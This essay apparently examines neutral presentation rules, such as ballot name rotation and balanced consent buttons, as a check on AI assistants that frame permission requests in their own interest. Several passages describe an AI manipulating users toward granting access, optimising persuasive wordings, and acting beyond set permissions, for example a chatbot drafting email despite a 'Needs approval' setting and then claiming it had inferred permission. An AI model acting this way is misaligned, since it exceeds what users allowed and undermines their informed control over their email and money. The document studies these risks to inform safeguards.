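# Neutral presentation rules as a limit on how a persuasive AI frames its requests

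## What an asker controls, and what a neutral presentation rule takes away

A neutral presentation rule limits how someone may present a choice to the person who has to make it. For example, some election laws vary the order of candidates' names from ballot to ballot, and some privacy regulations require the "decline" button to be as easy to use as the "accept" button. Such rules exist because the asker (the person, firm or AI system requesting a decision) usually designs the question and often gains from one of the answers. The rules take one or more features of the presentation out of the asker's control by fixing them, balancing them or leaving them to chance.

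AI agents are language models with tools that let them act on a user's files and accounts. They need permission for much of what they do, so requests for permission have become an everyday matter. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents, most of which relied on frequent prompts asking the user to approve an action. In each case, the company that designs the prompt also wants people to use the agent.

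### One request, written twice

Suppose an assistant has just helped a user, Ruth, find a duplicate charge on her card. The firm behind the assistant earns more when users grant it standing access to their email and payments, meaning permission that holds until they withdraw it. Left to write its own request, the assistant might produce this:

> Good thing we caught that charge! I can keep watching for the next one if I stay connected to your inbox and your card.
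>
> **[ KEEP ME PROTECTED ]**  [ ask me later ]
>
> *Protection starts tonight. You can change this in Settings.*

Under a neutral presentation rule, Ruth would see something closer to this:

> The assistant is asking for standing access to your email and your payment card. With this access it can read and send email and make payments without asking you each time. You can withdraw access at any time.
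>
> [ Allow ]  [ Do not allow ]
>
> If you choose neither, the assistant gets no access.

Here both buttons have the same size and colour, and their order is random. The two pairs of buttons follow an example in *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024), the California Privacy Protection Agency's enforcement advisory on the state's privacy law. The advisory treats a choice between "yes" and "ask me later" as unequal and one between "yes" and "no" as equal.

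Side by side, the two versions show seven things that an asker controls.

| What the asker controls | The assistant's version | The neutral version | Do the usual rules reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Keep me protected" | "Allow" | Yes, through plain-language and balance requirements |
| Order of options | Yes comes first | A random draw decides | Yes, on many ballots |
| Response buttons | A bold yes, a faint "ask me later", no way to refuse | Two equal buttons | Yes, in privacy law |
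| Default (what happens if Ruth does nothing) | Access starts tonight | No access | Partly, where the law requires a clear act of consent |
| Timing | Just after a success | Just after a success | Seldom |
| Whether to ask at all | The assistant decides | The assistant decides | Seldom |
| Surrounding conversation | Whatever the assistant likes | Whatever the assistant likes | Seldom |

The last three rows are the same in both versions. Ruth still reads the neutral request just after the assistant has saved her money and told her whatever it chose to about the charge.

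The California advisory has the same gap. It gives businesses five questions about their designs: whether the language is easy to read, whether it avoids jargon, and whether saying "no" takes a longer path, more effort or more time than saying "yes". None of them covers when the request appears or what the business said beforehand. The statute is broader. It defines a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", and a regulator could try to apply those words to timing.

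An asker also controls whether to ask at all, and Michael and Roesner found working products that acted without asking. The Claude chatbot offers three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and when the researchers asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. ChatGPT's agent mode works through a remote browser where the researchers could not set permissions, and it opened Gmail there freely. A rule about the wording of requests doesn't help a user who never sees one. Asking too often is also a problem, because people who see too many prompts tend to grant more than they should.

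### Framing, informing and selective emphasis

A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented that can change the answer without changing what is being chosen. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) describes the classic example from medicine, in which people are far more likely to agree to a risky procedure when they hear that 90 percent of patients are alive after five years than when they hear that 10 percent are dead. The order of the options and the default are also frames. *Which Way to Nudge* (Goldin, 2016) cites experiments in which the default shaped people's decisions about online privacy, and another study in which the strength of a default depended on the order of the options. A rule that fixes one feature may therefore change how much another one matters.

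Informing differs from framing because it gives the person a new fact. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, illustrates the difference with a surgeon who wants a patient's consent to an operation for throat cancer. She will tell him about the feeding tube and the painful recovery in any case. Her only framing decision is whether to say that four in five comparable patients are free of cancer for at least five years, or that one in five still suffer from it.

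A rough test of whether two versions differ only in framing is whether someone who had read one would learn anything from the other. Ruth learns nothing when "Keep me protected" becomes "Allow", so that change is one of framing. The sentence about sending email and making payments without asking each time is new information to her. The neutral version of her request therefore gives her information as well as reframing the question, and a fair comparison of the two versions would have to separate those effects.

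Selective emphasis falls between framing and informing. Everything the asker says is true, but the asker creates a slant by choosing which truths to say. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives the example of a question about regulation. One answer emphasizes consumer protection and accountability, another emphasizes compliance costs and lost flexibility, and both are factually defensible. Camargo calls these two framings, but they fail the test above because a reader of the first answer would learn something from the second. The assistant's remark about the duplicate charge works in the same way. It is true and relevant, but the assistant could just as truthfully have said that software able to pay a bill can also pay a fraudulent one.

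When two frames carry the same facts, a rule can pick one, or alternate between them, and the user loses no information. Selective emphasis can't be swapped this way. To control it, a regulator would have to judge which facts belong in the request and how much space each deserves, which is a much larger role than deciding the layout of a screen.

### Three ways of being neutral

People who call a presentation neutral can mean three things. They may mean that someone other than the asker set the form, as when a regulator writes the text of the request Ruth sees and every assistant has to use it. They may mean that the form treats both answers alike, whoever wrote it. Or they may mean that the form was chosen at random, as when a lottery decides whether Ruth sees "Allow" or "Do not allow" first.

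A form can be neutral in one of these senses and slanted in another. A regulator worried about fraud might open the request with a warning and put "Do not allow" at the top of the options. That form would favour refusal even though the assistant had no say in it. According to the *Candidate Name Order Project*, some American states use the result of the previous election to set the order of names on the ballot, so the order can favour one side without any of this year's candidates having chosen it.

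Two buttons on a single screen can match in size, colour and wording, but one has to come first, so their order can be balanced only across many users. An asker who drafts a balanced form can also still favour one answer. The assistant could offer Ruth one reason for granting access and one against, each a sentence long, but choose a weak reason against.

A single lottery draw can produce a lopsided result. For its 2008 presidential primary, New Hampshire drew a letter and listed the candidates alphabetically from there, according to Ballot Access News. The letter was "z", and no candidate's name began with it, so the list ran in ordinary alphabetical order, with Hillary Clinton fourth from the top of the 21 Democrats and Barack Obama fourth from the bottom. Repeated draws make such an outcome less of a worry, and the Center for Civic Design's *Best Practices Ballot Order* (2025) suggests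 adding rotation, which puts every candidate first on some of the ballots. In Ruth's case, a fresh draw for each user would have a similar effect. But random draws don't help if every form in the set favors the assistant, as when the lottery chooses between "Keep me protected" and "Stay safe".

### The objection that no presentation is neutral

Sunstein and Thaler argue that influence over people's choices is unavoidable. Their example is a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director has to put the food in some order, and Sunstein and Thaler consider four policies: the order she thinks would leave customers best off, a random order, the order that would make them as obese as possible, and the order that gives them what she thinks they would choose on their own.

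Sunstein and Thaler dismiss the random order and the obesity plan in a single rhetorical question. They argue that the last policy, which sounds neutral, is often empty, because customers whose choices depend on the arrangement may have no earlier preference for the director to copy. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, likewise points to behavioural economists' finding that people lack a stable ranking of the alternatives. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, repeats that "choice architecture", the context in which people decide, cannot be avoided, and that objecting to it as such is pointless.

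All of this applies to Ruth. Her screen has to show some words in some order, and something has to happen if she ignores it. If "neutral" means "without effect on the answer", then no rule could make any version of the request neutral.

A rule can require less than that. The presentation only has to be independent of the asker's interest, which we can check by imagining that interest reversed. Suppose the firm lost money each time a user granted access. If it could write its own request, it would completely rewrite the first version, with a bold "Keep my accounts private" and a faint link for granting access. A form fixed by an impartial regulator or chosen by a fair lottery would stay the same. That form may still push Ruth toward one answer, but nobody with a stake in her answer chose the direction.

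The cafeteria example is a poor guide to cases where the asker has a stake in the answer. A random order of dishes looks wasteful compared with the order a well-meaning director would pick, but much better compared with the one the dessert supplier would pick. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, accept Thaler and Sunstein's point that context always influences behaviour, but reply that intervening on purpose brings responsibilities that the mere existence of a context does not. They are writing about governments, but a firm that designs a consent screen also intervenes on purpose. The public seems to make a similar distinction. Sunstein (2019) reports, from evidence that includes a nationally representative survey, that support for nudges drops when people suspect the motives of those behind them.

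The reply has drawbacks. Miller (2012), in *Election by Lottery*, points out that an order nobody designed to favour anyone can still decide an election, and regards the result as an arbitrary and avoidable error in the vote. Similarly, if Ruth would have answered differently with the buttons in the other order, a lottery has protected her from the firm but left her decision to luck. The California agency's standard also differs from independence. Its advisory states that dark patterns are "about effect, not intent", so a design that unintentionally impairs choice can still break the law. Strict independence from every purpose would also rule out helpful steering. The "no access" default in the neutral version protects a user who ignores the screen, and whoever wrote the rule chose it for that reason. Independence from the asker permits such a default, but someone then has to defend it on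 its merits.

### When the asker is an AI system

A firm that prints a form can test a few wordings but must then send everyone the one that worked best. An AI assistant can try thousands of wordings on its users, keep the ones that get the most agreement, and write a new one for each user based on what that user has told it. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) describes consent dialogs whose language follows the user's earlier actions, and prompts that turn assertive or urgent when a user hesitates. It presents these as things AI can do and does not measure how well they work. Camargo describes a possible mechanism in which a separate layer raises the probability of words that suit a chosen frame as the model generates text, and can do so more strongly for users who seem receptive. Camargo presents this as technically feasible and does not claim that current products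 do it, but cites randomized experiments in which personalized conversations with language models changed people's beliefs. A list of banned frames is weak protection against such an assistant, because a search over thousands of wordings will find frames that are not on the list. If someone else fixes the whole form, the assistant cannot vary the form's wording, though it can still experiment with what it says beforehand. Designers of permission systems have mostly worked on other dangers, such as outsiders who plant malicious instructions in the text an agent reads. All but one of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey were designed on the assumption that the agent and the company providing it are benign.

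## Name order on ballots and the laws that rotate it

Elections offer the best measurements of how much an asker could gain by choosing the order of the options. Several American states draw lots for the order of names on the ballot or change the order from one district to the next. Legislators adopted these rules to be fair to candidates, but the rules also create natural experiments, because similar groups of voters see the same names in different orders and the returns show how the votes shifted.

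### Why the first name gains votes

In November 1992, voters in Cleveland, Ohio, faced more than 40 county and statewide races, including those for sheriff, county treasurer and many judgeships. In *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, Miller and Krosnick (1998) argue that some people who come to vote for president feel obliged to fill in the rest of the ballot, even when they know nothing about the candidates. Such voters may settle for the first acceptable option, which the social scientist Herbert Simon called satisficing. They have no reason to read past the first name because nothing on the ballot counts against it.

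Voters who know a little about the candidates can also favour the early names, but for a different reason. People usually judge an option by looking for reasons to choose it, and they tire as they go down a list, so they find more reasons to choose the early names. When voters can think only of objections, they find more objections to the early names, which helps the last one. *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* (MacInnis, Miller and colleagues, 2021) adds that name order may also influence well-informed voters if they have found good reasons for and against every candidate and cannot decide.

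Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, use a simple model of when a voter stops reading the ballot. The voter reads on only while *p* × *g* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that this one vote decides the race, *g* is what the voter expects to gain by finding a better candidate further down, and *c* is the effort of considering another name. In a large electorate *p* is tiny, so even a slight effort can be enough to stop the voter reading. The model predicts that order effects are larger when a race has many candidates and when voters know little about them, and that the last candidate gains nothing from being listed last.

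All of this applies to lists that people read. Miller and Krosnick review dozens of experiments in which people saw the options, and nearly all found a bias toward the early ones. Students taking multiple-choice tests, for example, did better when the correct answer came first. When people hear the options, they overwhelmingly tend to pick the last one, probably because they can't linger over the first option while the second is being read out, and the last is still fresh when they answer. A rule that put "Do not allow" first to protect users could therefore backfire if a voice assistant read the two options aloud.

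### From alphabetical lists to lotteries and rotation

Alphabetical order is the simplest rule and leaves officials no discretion, but it puts a candidate named Adams at the top of the ballot in every election. Other rules favor the winners of past elections. Until 1975, California listed incumbents first in most statewide elections. Florida law gives first place on every ballot to the governor's party, according to a news release from Ohio State University. In *Election by Lottery*, Miller warns that some of these state procedures entrench major-party incumbents.

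California's Supreme Court struck down the state's practices of listing incumbents first and listing candidates alphabetically in *Gould v. Grubb* (1975), holding that both denied other candidates equal protection of the law. The legislature replaced them with a lottery, which Ho and Imai describe. Officials write each letter of the alphabet on a slip of paper, seal the slips in identical opaque capsules, shake the container "vigorously" and draw the capsules one at a time in public. The order drawn replaces the ordinary alphabet for that election, and it applies to the second and third letters of a name as well as the first. The draw takes place after candidates have filed, so nobody can decide whether to run based on where their name will appear. Ho and Imai tested 23 of these alphabets and found no sign that the draws were not random.

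California also rotates the names for statewide offices. The drawn order applies in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each later district, the name that was first in the previous one moves to the bottom.

Suppose that Adams, Campbell, Carlson and Wong are running for a statewide office, and that the draw produces the alphabet California used in its 2003 recall election. Its first eight letters were:

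R W Q O J M V A

Wong comes first because W is the second letter drawn. Adams follows, since A is the eighth letter and C only the seventeenth. Carlson and Campbell share their first two letters, so the third decides between them, and R comes before M. The ballots then look like this:

| Place | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wong | Adams | Carlson | Campbell |
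| 2 | Adams | Carlson | Campbell | Wong |
| 3 | Carlson | Campbell | Wong | Adams |
| 4 | Campbell | Wong | Adams | Carlson |

District 5 starts again with Wong, and each candidate ends up first in 20 of the 80 districts.

Suppose that every district casts 10,000 votes and that 4 percent of voters pick whichever name is listed first. If every district used District 1's order, Wong would get all 32,000 of those votes. With rotation, each candidate gets 8,000 and the advantage cancels out, although 32,000 people have still voted by position.

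Rotation leaves one imbalance because moving the top name to the bottom keeps the other names in the same order. Carlson is therefore listed above Campbell in three of the four orders. Voters who would accept only those two, and who choose whichever comes first, will choose Carlson in 60 of the 80 districts. Randomizing the order on every ballot would split these voters evenly.

Ohio rotates names by precinct, a much smaller unit. Miller and Krosnick describe how officials there list a county's precincts, put the candidates in alphabetical order for the first, move the top name to the bottom for the second, and continue down the list. For absentee voters, they change the order from one ballot to the next.

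California's local races set the name order by lottery but don't rotate it, so every voter in a city council election sees the same order, with the same candidate first.

### What the natural experiments found

Ho and Imai used the California lottery to study statewide elections from 1978 to 2002, with district-level returns for 473 candidates in 80 races. For each candidate, they took the average vote share in districts where that candidate was listed first and subtracted the average share in the other districts. In the example above, Wong's estimate would compare Districts 1, 5, 9 and so on with the remaining 60. They then averaged the estimates by party.

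| Gain from first place, in percentage points (standard error) | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 (0.46) | 1.89 (0.32) |
| Republicans | −0.06 (0.53) | 2.16 (0.46) |
| Greens | 0.56 (0.17) | 3.15 (1.16) |
| Libertarians | 0.23 (0.02) | 6.59 (1.42) |
| Nonpartisan candidates | 1.95 (0.30) | 3.44 (0.78) |

Party labels probably explain much of the difference between the two columns. A voter who knows nothing else about the candidates can still choose by party in a general election, but not in a primary, where everyone on a party's list has the same label. Minor-party candidates' gains in general elections are small, but they matter to people who receive less than 1 percent of the vote. In 7 of the 59 primaries that Ho and Imai examined, the runner-up's gain from being listed first might have exceeded the margin of defeat.

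Ho and Imai pooled many races because a single one can mislead. An earlier study had found that George W. Bush received 9.5 percentage points more of California's vote in 2000 where he was listed first on the ballot than where he was listed last. But the lottery made only one draw for that race, and California numbers its districts from north to south. By chance, the districts where Bush was listed first also had more registered Republicans. Registration rates, which the state recorded before anyone saw a ballot, showed almost the same pattern as Bush's votes. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other positions instead of only the last, his gain shrank to about one point and was not statistically significant.

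Other researchers dispute the near-zero results for the major parties. According to MacInnis and colleagues, Ho and Imai's data contained many entry errors, and their analysis did not adjust for party registration in each district. Pasek and colleagues corrected both problems in *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, which covers 402 candidates in 76 statewide general elections in California. They found a small advantage for being listed first with every method they tried. More than 93 percent of the candidates did better when they were listed first.

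The two sets of results differ less than they seem to. A count of how many candidates gained does not show how much they gained, and Pasek and colleagues call the effect small. Ho and Imai's standard errors were about half a point, so their data could not rule out a gain of nearly one point for a Democrat or a Republican, and even a smaller gain can decide a close election.

Miller and Krosnick found larger effects in Ohio. They studied 118 races in the state's three largest counties in 1992 and found a statistically significant effect of name order in 57 of them, or 48 percent. Nearly all of these effects favoured candidates listed early. On average, a candidate in these 57 races gained 2.3 percentage points from being listed first instead of last. That average leaves out the races where the effect was too small to detect, so it overstates the gain in a typical race. If officials had used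 a single order throughout a county, their choice of order could have changed the winner in four of the 118 races.

MacInnis and colleagues found an advantage for being listed first in 86 percent of 84 tests in New Hampshire. In the 2016 presidential race, being listed first gained Donald Trump 1.7 percentage points and Hillary Clinton 1.5. Order effects had seemed less likely in New Hampshire because its residents are unusually engaged in politics and its general-election ballots group each party's candidates in one column. A Colorado study of similar ballots had found no clear effect.

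The largest estimates come from primaries. New York City rotated the order of names by precinct in its 1998 Democratic primary, and Koppell and Steen's *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes* found that being listed first helped candidates in 71 of 79 contests. Darren Grant studied the 2014 Texas primaries and runoffs, where each county drew its own ballot order. He estimated that moving from last to first on the ballot raised a candidate's vote share by nearly ten percentage points in low-profile races, especially judicial ones.

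The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed Grant's paper in *A Bayesian take on ballot order effects*, after a reader asked whether smaller estimates in earlier research should raise the burden of proof. Gelman sees no use in testing whether ballot order matters, because nobody doubts that it does. He thinks the open question is how large the effect is in each kind of election. He would not say whether ten points is plausible. He found the analysis complicated, wanted to see plots of the data, and could not work out why Grant had left out the candidate with the fewest votes in each race.

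A Bayesian would start from the earlier estimates and move only part of the way toward ten, depending on how much they trust the new data. Some of the gap comes from what each study measures. Grant compared first place with last, whereas Ho and Imai compared first place with the average of all the others, which usually gives a smaller number. Grant also studied primaries and obscure offices, where almost all researchers find larger effects.

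Two recent studies of California's local elections cover far more races. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, analysed 29,076 of them from 1995 to 2021. Candidates listed first received 33 percent of the vote on average and the others 22.9 percent, but most of this gap arises because candidates listed later are more often in crowded races, where the vote is split more ways. Half the candidates in a two-person race are listed later, compared with nine out of ten in a ten-person race. Among races with the same number of candidates, the gain from being listed first was between 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points. Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, found a gain of 1.51 points in about 23,000 local elections, many of them the same ones.

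A gain of this size still changes who holds office. Freeder and colleagues estimate that being listed first raises a candidate's probability of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) had found a similar increase of four to five points in California's city council and school board elections.

Firoozi and Carney also found that in races with five or more candidates, the last name on the list gained about half as much as the first. Ho and Imai's model rules out a gain for the last name. Some voters apparently skip the middle of a long list, so a fair rotation has to share the last position among the candidates too. The usual method does this, since each name appears last as often as it appears first.

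### Where order matters most

Voters rely on ballot order most when they have little other information. In Franklin County, Ohio, Miller and Krosnick found that Bill Clinton and George H. W. Bush each gained less than half a point from being first instead of last in 1992, and neither difference was statistically significant. On the same ballots, two of the three candidates for chief justice of the state's supreme court gained about six points each. Across all 118 races, the effect was 1.3 points smaller when the ballot showed the candidates' parties, and it shrank as newspaper coverage increased.

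Firoozi and Carney found the same pattern across local offices. The gain from being listed first was close to zero in races for mayor and reached about four points in races for finance officer and school superintendent. The effect was smaller for offices that people searched for more often on Google.

The evidence about voters' education is weaker. Miller and Krosnick compared five races that were on the ballot in all three of their Ohio counties. The average effect was 3.7 points in Franklin County, 1.7 in Hamilton and 1.1 in Cuyahoga. Exit polls suggested that Franklin's voters had the least education, which Miller and Krosnick consider the best explanation. But Franklin also used voting machines with levers or buttons, while the other two used punch cards, and three counties are too few to establish that education caused the difference.

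Researchers also disagree about whether the timing of an election changes the effect of name order. Freeder and colleagues expected stronger effects when a local race shares the ballot with a presidential one, because the presidential race brings out people who have not followed local politics. They estimated a gain of 1.5 points in such elections and 1.1 points in local elections held at other times, but chance could explain the difference. Meredith and Salant found no clear difference either. Pasek and colleagues, who studied statewide races, found larger effects in years with higher turnout.

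First place also helps some candidates more than others. Freeder and colleagues found that, among non-incumbents, it added 1.9 percentage points to the vote share of non-white candidates and 1.2 points to that of white candidates. They inferred race from names, so the categories are approximate. Firoozi and Carney found that incumbents gained about three times as much from first place as other candidates. In races without an incumbent, candidates whose job title suggested relevant experience, such as teachers running for the school board, gained two to four times as much as the rest. Perhaps the voters affected by name order read down the list until they reach someone who looks qualified, rather than blindly choosing the first name.

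A lottery gives each candidate the same chance of being listed first, but it doesn't necessarily treat them alike, because being first may win the election for a teacher and do little for a retired accountant.

Ruth's decision about whether to give an AI assistant access to her email and payment card resembles the race for school superintendent in that she may know little about what standing access involves and has no party label to guide her. But she has only two options, and most name-order effects grow with the length of the list. Her answer also settles the matter, so *p* in Ho and Imai's model equals 1 for her but is close to zero for a voter, which gives her a much better reason to read to the end. These differences suggest that the order of two buttons would influence a careful user less than the order of names influences a voter in an obscure race. The gap would narrow for someone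 approving their twentieth request of the day, for whom each answer seems to matter little and reading has become a chore.

### The place of a proposition

Many American states also put propositions to their voters, who answer yes or no to each. The record in Texas and California shows no sign that a proposition's place on the ballot affects its approval, either because tired voters turn against measures at the end of a long list or because voters approve the first ones too readily.

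Texas usually votes on technical amendments to its constitution, in odd-numbered years when no major candidates are running. California's measures are often controversial, get wide publicity and share the ballot with prominent races. If a measure's place on the ballot influenced only poorly informed voters, or mattered only on crowded ballots, the effect should have shown up in at least one of the two states.

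This finding is compatible with the research on candidates. Candidates for one office compete for the same vote, so a voter who stops at the first name takes a vote away from the others, whereas a voter can approve every proposition. The order of "yes" and "no" within a single proposition is much closer to the order of two candidates, or of Ruth's two buttons, but research on the order of propositions doesn't test it.

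When an assistant has several requests to make, a rule about which answer appears first would not control which request the user sees first. The Texas and California results give some reason to think that the order of questions matters less than the order of answers, at least when the questions are unrelated. But an assistant could easily choose related requests and open with a small one that makes the next seem natural.

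### Ballot order in court

Candidates and parties have challenged ordering rules in American courts for decades, and for much of that time the evidence was poor. In *Gould v. Grubb*, California's Supreme Court relied heavily on two studies, one of which found that first place gave an advantage of five percentage points or more. Miller and Krosnick later pointed out that this study reported no tests of statistical significance and that the other's tests were miscalculated. In their view, most of the political scientists who testified in such cases turned out to be right, although the research at the time did not support them.

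Researchers still disagree about the effect of ballot order, despite better data. Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005), in *How Much is Enough?*, examined California's 1998 general election with such lawsuits in mind and found little systematic evidence that position affected the vote. In 2006, New Hampshire's Supreme Court required the state to rotate candidates' names after receiving an expert report on the state's primaries, which used part of the research that MacInnis and colleagues later published. Two of them, Miller and Krosnick, disclose that they received salaries from the campaign committees of two New Hampshire politicians, one of whom is a co-author. This interest is a reason to give weight to results from researchers with no part in the litigation, such as the recent ones from California, though it does not make the findings wrong.

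Florida's rule shows how hard it can be to prove a legal injury from an average effect. Krosnick has said that the top place on Florida's ballots "almost certainly" won the state for George W. Bush in 2000, when his brother Jeb was governor. Bush's official margin was 537 votes out of almost six million, or about one hundredth of a percentage point. An effect far too small for any of these studies to detect could have produced that margin, so none of them can confirm that ballot order decided the result.

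In *Jacobson v. Florida Secretary of State*, Democratic voters and organizations challenged the Florida rule, and a federal trial judge struck it down in 2019. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, threw out that decision in 2020 because the challengers lacked standing, meaning the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue. The court held that a voter suffers no such injury merely because a preferred candidate is less likely to win. The challengers had also sued the wrong official, since Florida's Secretary of State does not control the county election supervisors who print the ballots. The appeals court therefore did not decide whether the rule was fair.

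A challenge to West Virginia's ballot order law got further. The law gives first place to the party whose candidate won the most votes in the state in the last presidential election. A federal trial judge ruled against the practice in 2020. In *Nelson v. Warner* (2021), the Fourth Circuit accepted that a candidate could bring the challenge but reversed the ruling and upheld the law. It found the burden on candidates and voters modest and justified by the state's interest in an orderly and uniform ballot.

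In January 2026, the US Supreme Court made it easier for candidates to sue over election rules. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections*, a congressman challenged the counting of mail ballots that arrive after election day. The Court held that candidates have standing to contest the rules for counting votes in their own elections, without showing that the rules will probably make them lose. A candidate who objects to the order of names could argue that the same reasoning applies, but a court would have to extend it from vote counting to ballot design.

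Even then, *Bost* would solve only part of the problem. It does not help voters who sue on their own behalf, and a candidate in Florida would still need to sue the officials who print the ballots. It also leaves the Fourth Circuit's reasoning in place, because the West Virginia challengers already had standing and lost on the merits. California and Ohio have shown that a legislature can adopt a neutral order if it accepts some extra printing and more complicated counting. If the party in power prefers to keep first place for itself, its opponents would have to convince a court that a gain of one or two percentage points is a serious burden.

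## Randomizing the presentation of a single request

Rotating the names on a ballot works because officials add the votes together, so the precincts where Adams came first offset those where Wong did. But Ruth's answer isn't combined with anyone else's. If she gives the assistant access to her email because "Allow" happened to come first, it doesn't help her that another user refused because "Do not allow" came first.

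### A coin toss among 1,000 users

Suppose 1,000 users receive a request like Ruth's, and the firm can present it in a frame that favours acceptance or one that favours refusal. Of these users, 300 would accept under either frame and 500 would refuse under either. These 800 are consistent choosers. The other 200 are frame-followers, who would accept under the first frame and refuse under the second.

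| Who sees which frame | Acceptances | Of these, produced by the frame | Refusals | Of these, produced by the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the asker's frame | 500 | 200 | 500 | 0 |
| Everyone sees the opposite frame | 300 | 0 | 700 | 200 |
| A coin toss decides for each user | about 400 | about 100 | about 600 | about 100 |

In every row, 200 answers depend on the frame. The coin toss only splits them, so that about 100 people grant access they would have refused on the other screen, and about 100 do the reverse.

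In an election among the same 1,000 people, Adams has 300 firm supporters, Wong has 500, and the other 200 people choose whoever is listed first. If every ballot lists Adams first, the two candidates tie. If a coin toss sets the order on each ballot, each candidate gains about 100 votes and Wong wins by about 600 to 400, the same 200-vote margin as among the people who ignored the order.

Even in a vote, frame-followers don't always cancel out. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that randomizing the wording of a referendum pulls the result toward 50 percent, because the frame-followers split evenly whatever everyone else thinks. This can matter when a measure needs a supermajority. Suppose 560 of 800 consistent voters, or 70 percent, support a measure that needs two-thirds. With 100 frame-followers added to each side, it gets 660 of 1,000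 votes, or 66 percent, and fails.

The two kinds of error also differ more for Ruth than for the candidates. She can usually grant access later if she refuses by mistake, but if she accepts by mistake, the assistant may read her mail and make payments before she notices, and withdrawing access won't undo that.

### Whether a framed yes counts as consent

Philosophers disagree about whether those 100 acceptances are a problem. Chwang (2015), in *Consent's Been Framed*, compares framing with ignorance. Someone can validly agree to buy a bicycle without knowing the risk of injury, or only because the seller described 90 percent of riders as satisfied instead of 10 percent as dissatisfied. Consent to surgery requires more, because the stakes are usually higher and doctors know much more than their patients. Chwang argues that if ignorance can invalidate a patient's consent, framing can too. As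 remedies, he rejects relying on what the patient would have said under another frame, disclosing all the frames, and looking for a neutral one. He wants medical teams to remove the framing effect itself, which he calls debiasing.

*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* (2024) defends the opposite view. A furniture seller who truthfully says that 90 percent of his couches last more than five years has deceived nobody, and the sale seems valid even if the buyer would have balked at hearing about the other 10 percent. The article questions whether debiasing works, and notes that a doctor who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to put one first, which introduces an order effect. It argues that if some frame is unavoidable, a doctor should choose the one that steers the patient toward what the patient wants.

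That last step assumes a doctor who acts in good faith, so it doesn't defend a firm that profits when Ruth agrees. The couch example is harder to dismiss because the seller profits too. If the example is sound, Ruth's consent is valid under either frame, and a neutral presentation rule needs some other justification, such as fairness.

Chwang limits his claim to medicine, but both of his reasons apply to Ruth's case. Ongoing access to her email and money matters more than a bicycle, and the firm knows far better than she does what its software will do with that access. If framing does invalidate consent like hers, a coin toss only partly solves the problem, because it reduces the number of invalid consents from 200 under the asker's frame to about 100.

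### Recovering preferences from the two frames

A coin toss also produces data about what people want. About 500 of the 1,000 users see each frame, and roughly 250 of the first group (50 percent) and 150 of the second (30 percent) accept. A regulator who sees only these rates cannot tell which users are frame-followers, but Goldin and Reck show how to calculate their number.

Their method relies on people who choose against the frame. The 30 percent who accepted when the frame favoured refusal must be consistent choosers, and so must the 50 percent who refused when it favoured acceptance. Because the coin toss made the two groups alike, both percentages apply to all 1,000 users:

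- Consistent share = 0.3 + (1 − 0.5) = 1 − (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.8
- Acceptance among consistent choosers = 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5 percent

Goldin and Reck illustrate the method with an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Suppose that 40 percent of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65 percent do when they have to opt out. The first figure suggests that most customers object and the second that most agree. By the same calculation, 75 percent of customers are consistent, and about 53 percent of those prefer to give permission.

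The calculation assumes that nobody defies the frame, a condition that Goldin and Reck call frame monotonicity. A defier might distrust a big, bright "yes" button and refuse, but accept a plainer request. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 users are defiers. Acceptance rates of 50 and 30 percent could then come from 250 users who always accept, 450 who always refuse, 250 frame-followers and the 50 defiers. The true acceptance rate among consistent choosers would be 250 out of 700, or 35.7 percent, but the formula would give 37.5 percent. Defiers always pull the estimate toward one half.

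The method also treats a consistent answer as a sign of what the person wants, so it misses any bias that affects the answer under both frames, such as impatience that leads someone to accept without reading either version.

Frame-followers' preferences are harder to establish. Even if nobody defies the frame, the share of all users who would prefer to grant access could range from 30 percent, if every frame-follower would rather refuse, to 50 percent, if every one would rather accept. The simplest way to narrow the range is to assume that frame-followers want the same things as everyone else, in which case 75 of the 200 would prefer to grant access.

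Goldin and Reck expect that assumption to fail in many settings, partly because people with more at stake have more reason to resist the frame. In their data on workplace pensions, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer joining the plan. They suggest comparing people who share characteristics such as education. They also suggest varying something, such as time pressure, that changes how easily people follow the frame without changing what they want.

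The correction to a simple average can be small. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) compares three ways of predicting what percentage of people would go unvaccinated if they had to make an active choice. A simple average of the results under the two frames, which is what a coin toss produces, predicts 32.3 percent. Goldin and Reck's method predicts 31.5 percent, and a method based on how long people take to answer predicts 33.8 percent.

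### Asking under both frames

These estimates describe groups and don't show whether Ruth herself is a frame-follower. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers a criterion that can apply to one person. Roughly, someone unambiguously chooses one option over another if they never pick the second when the first is available. By this criterion, Ruth's acceptance counts only if she would accept under every frame.

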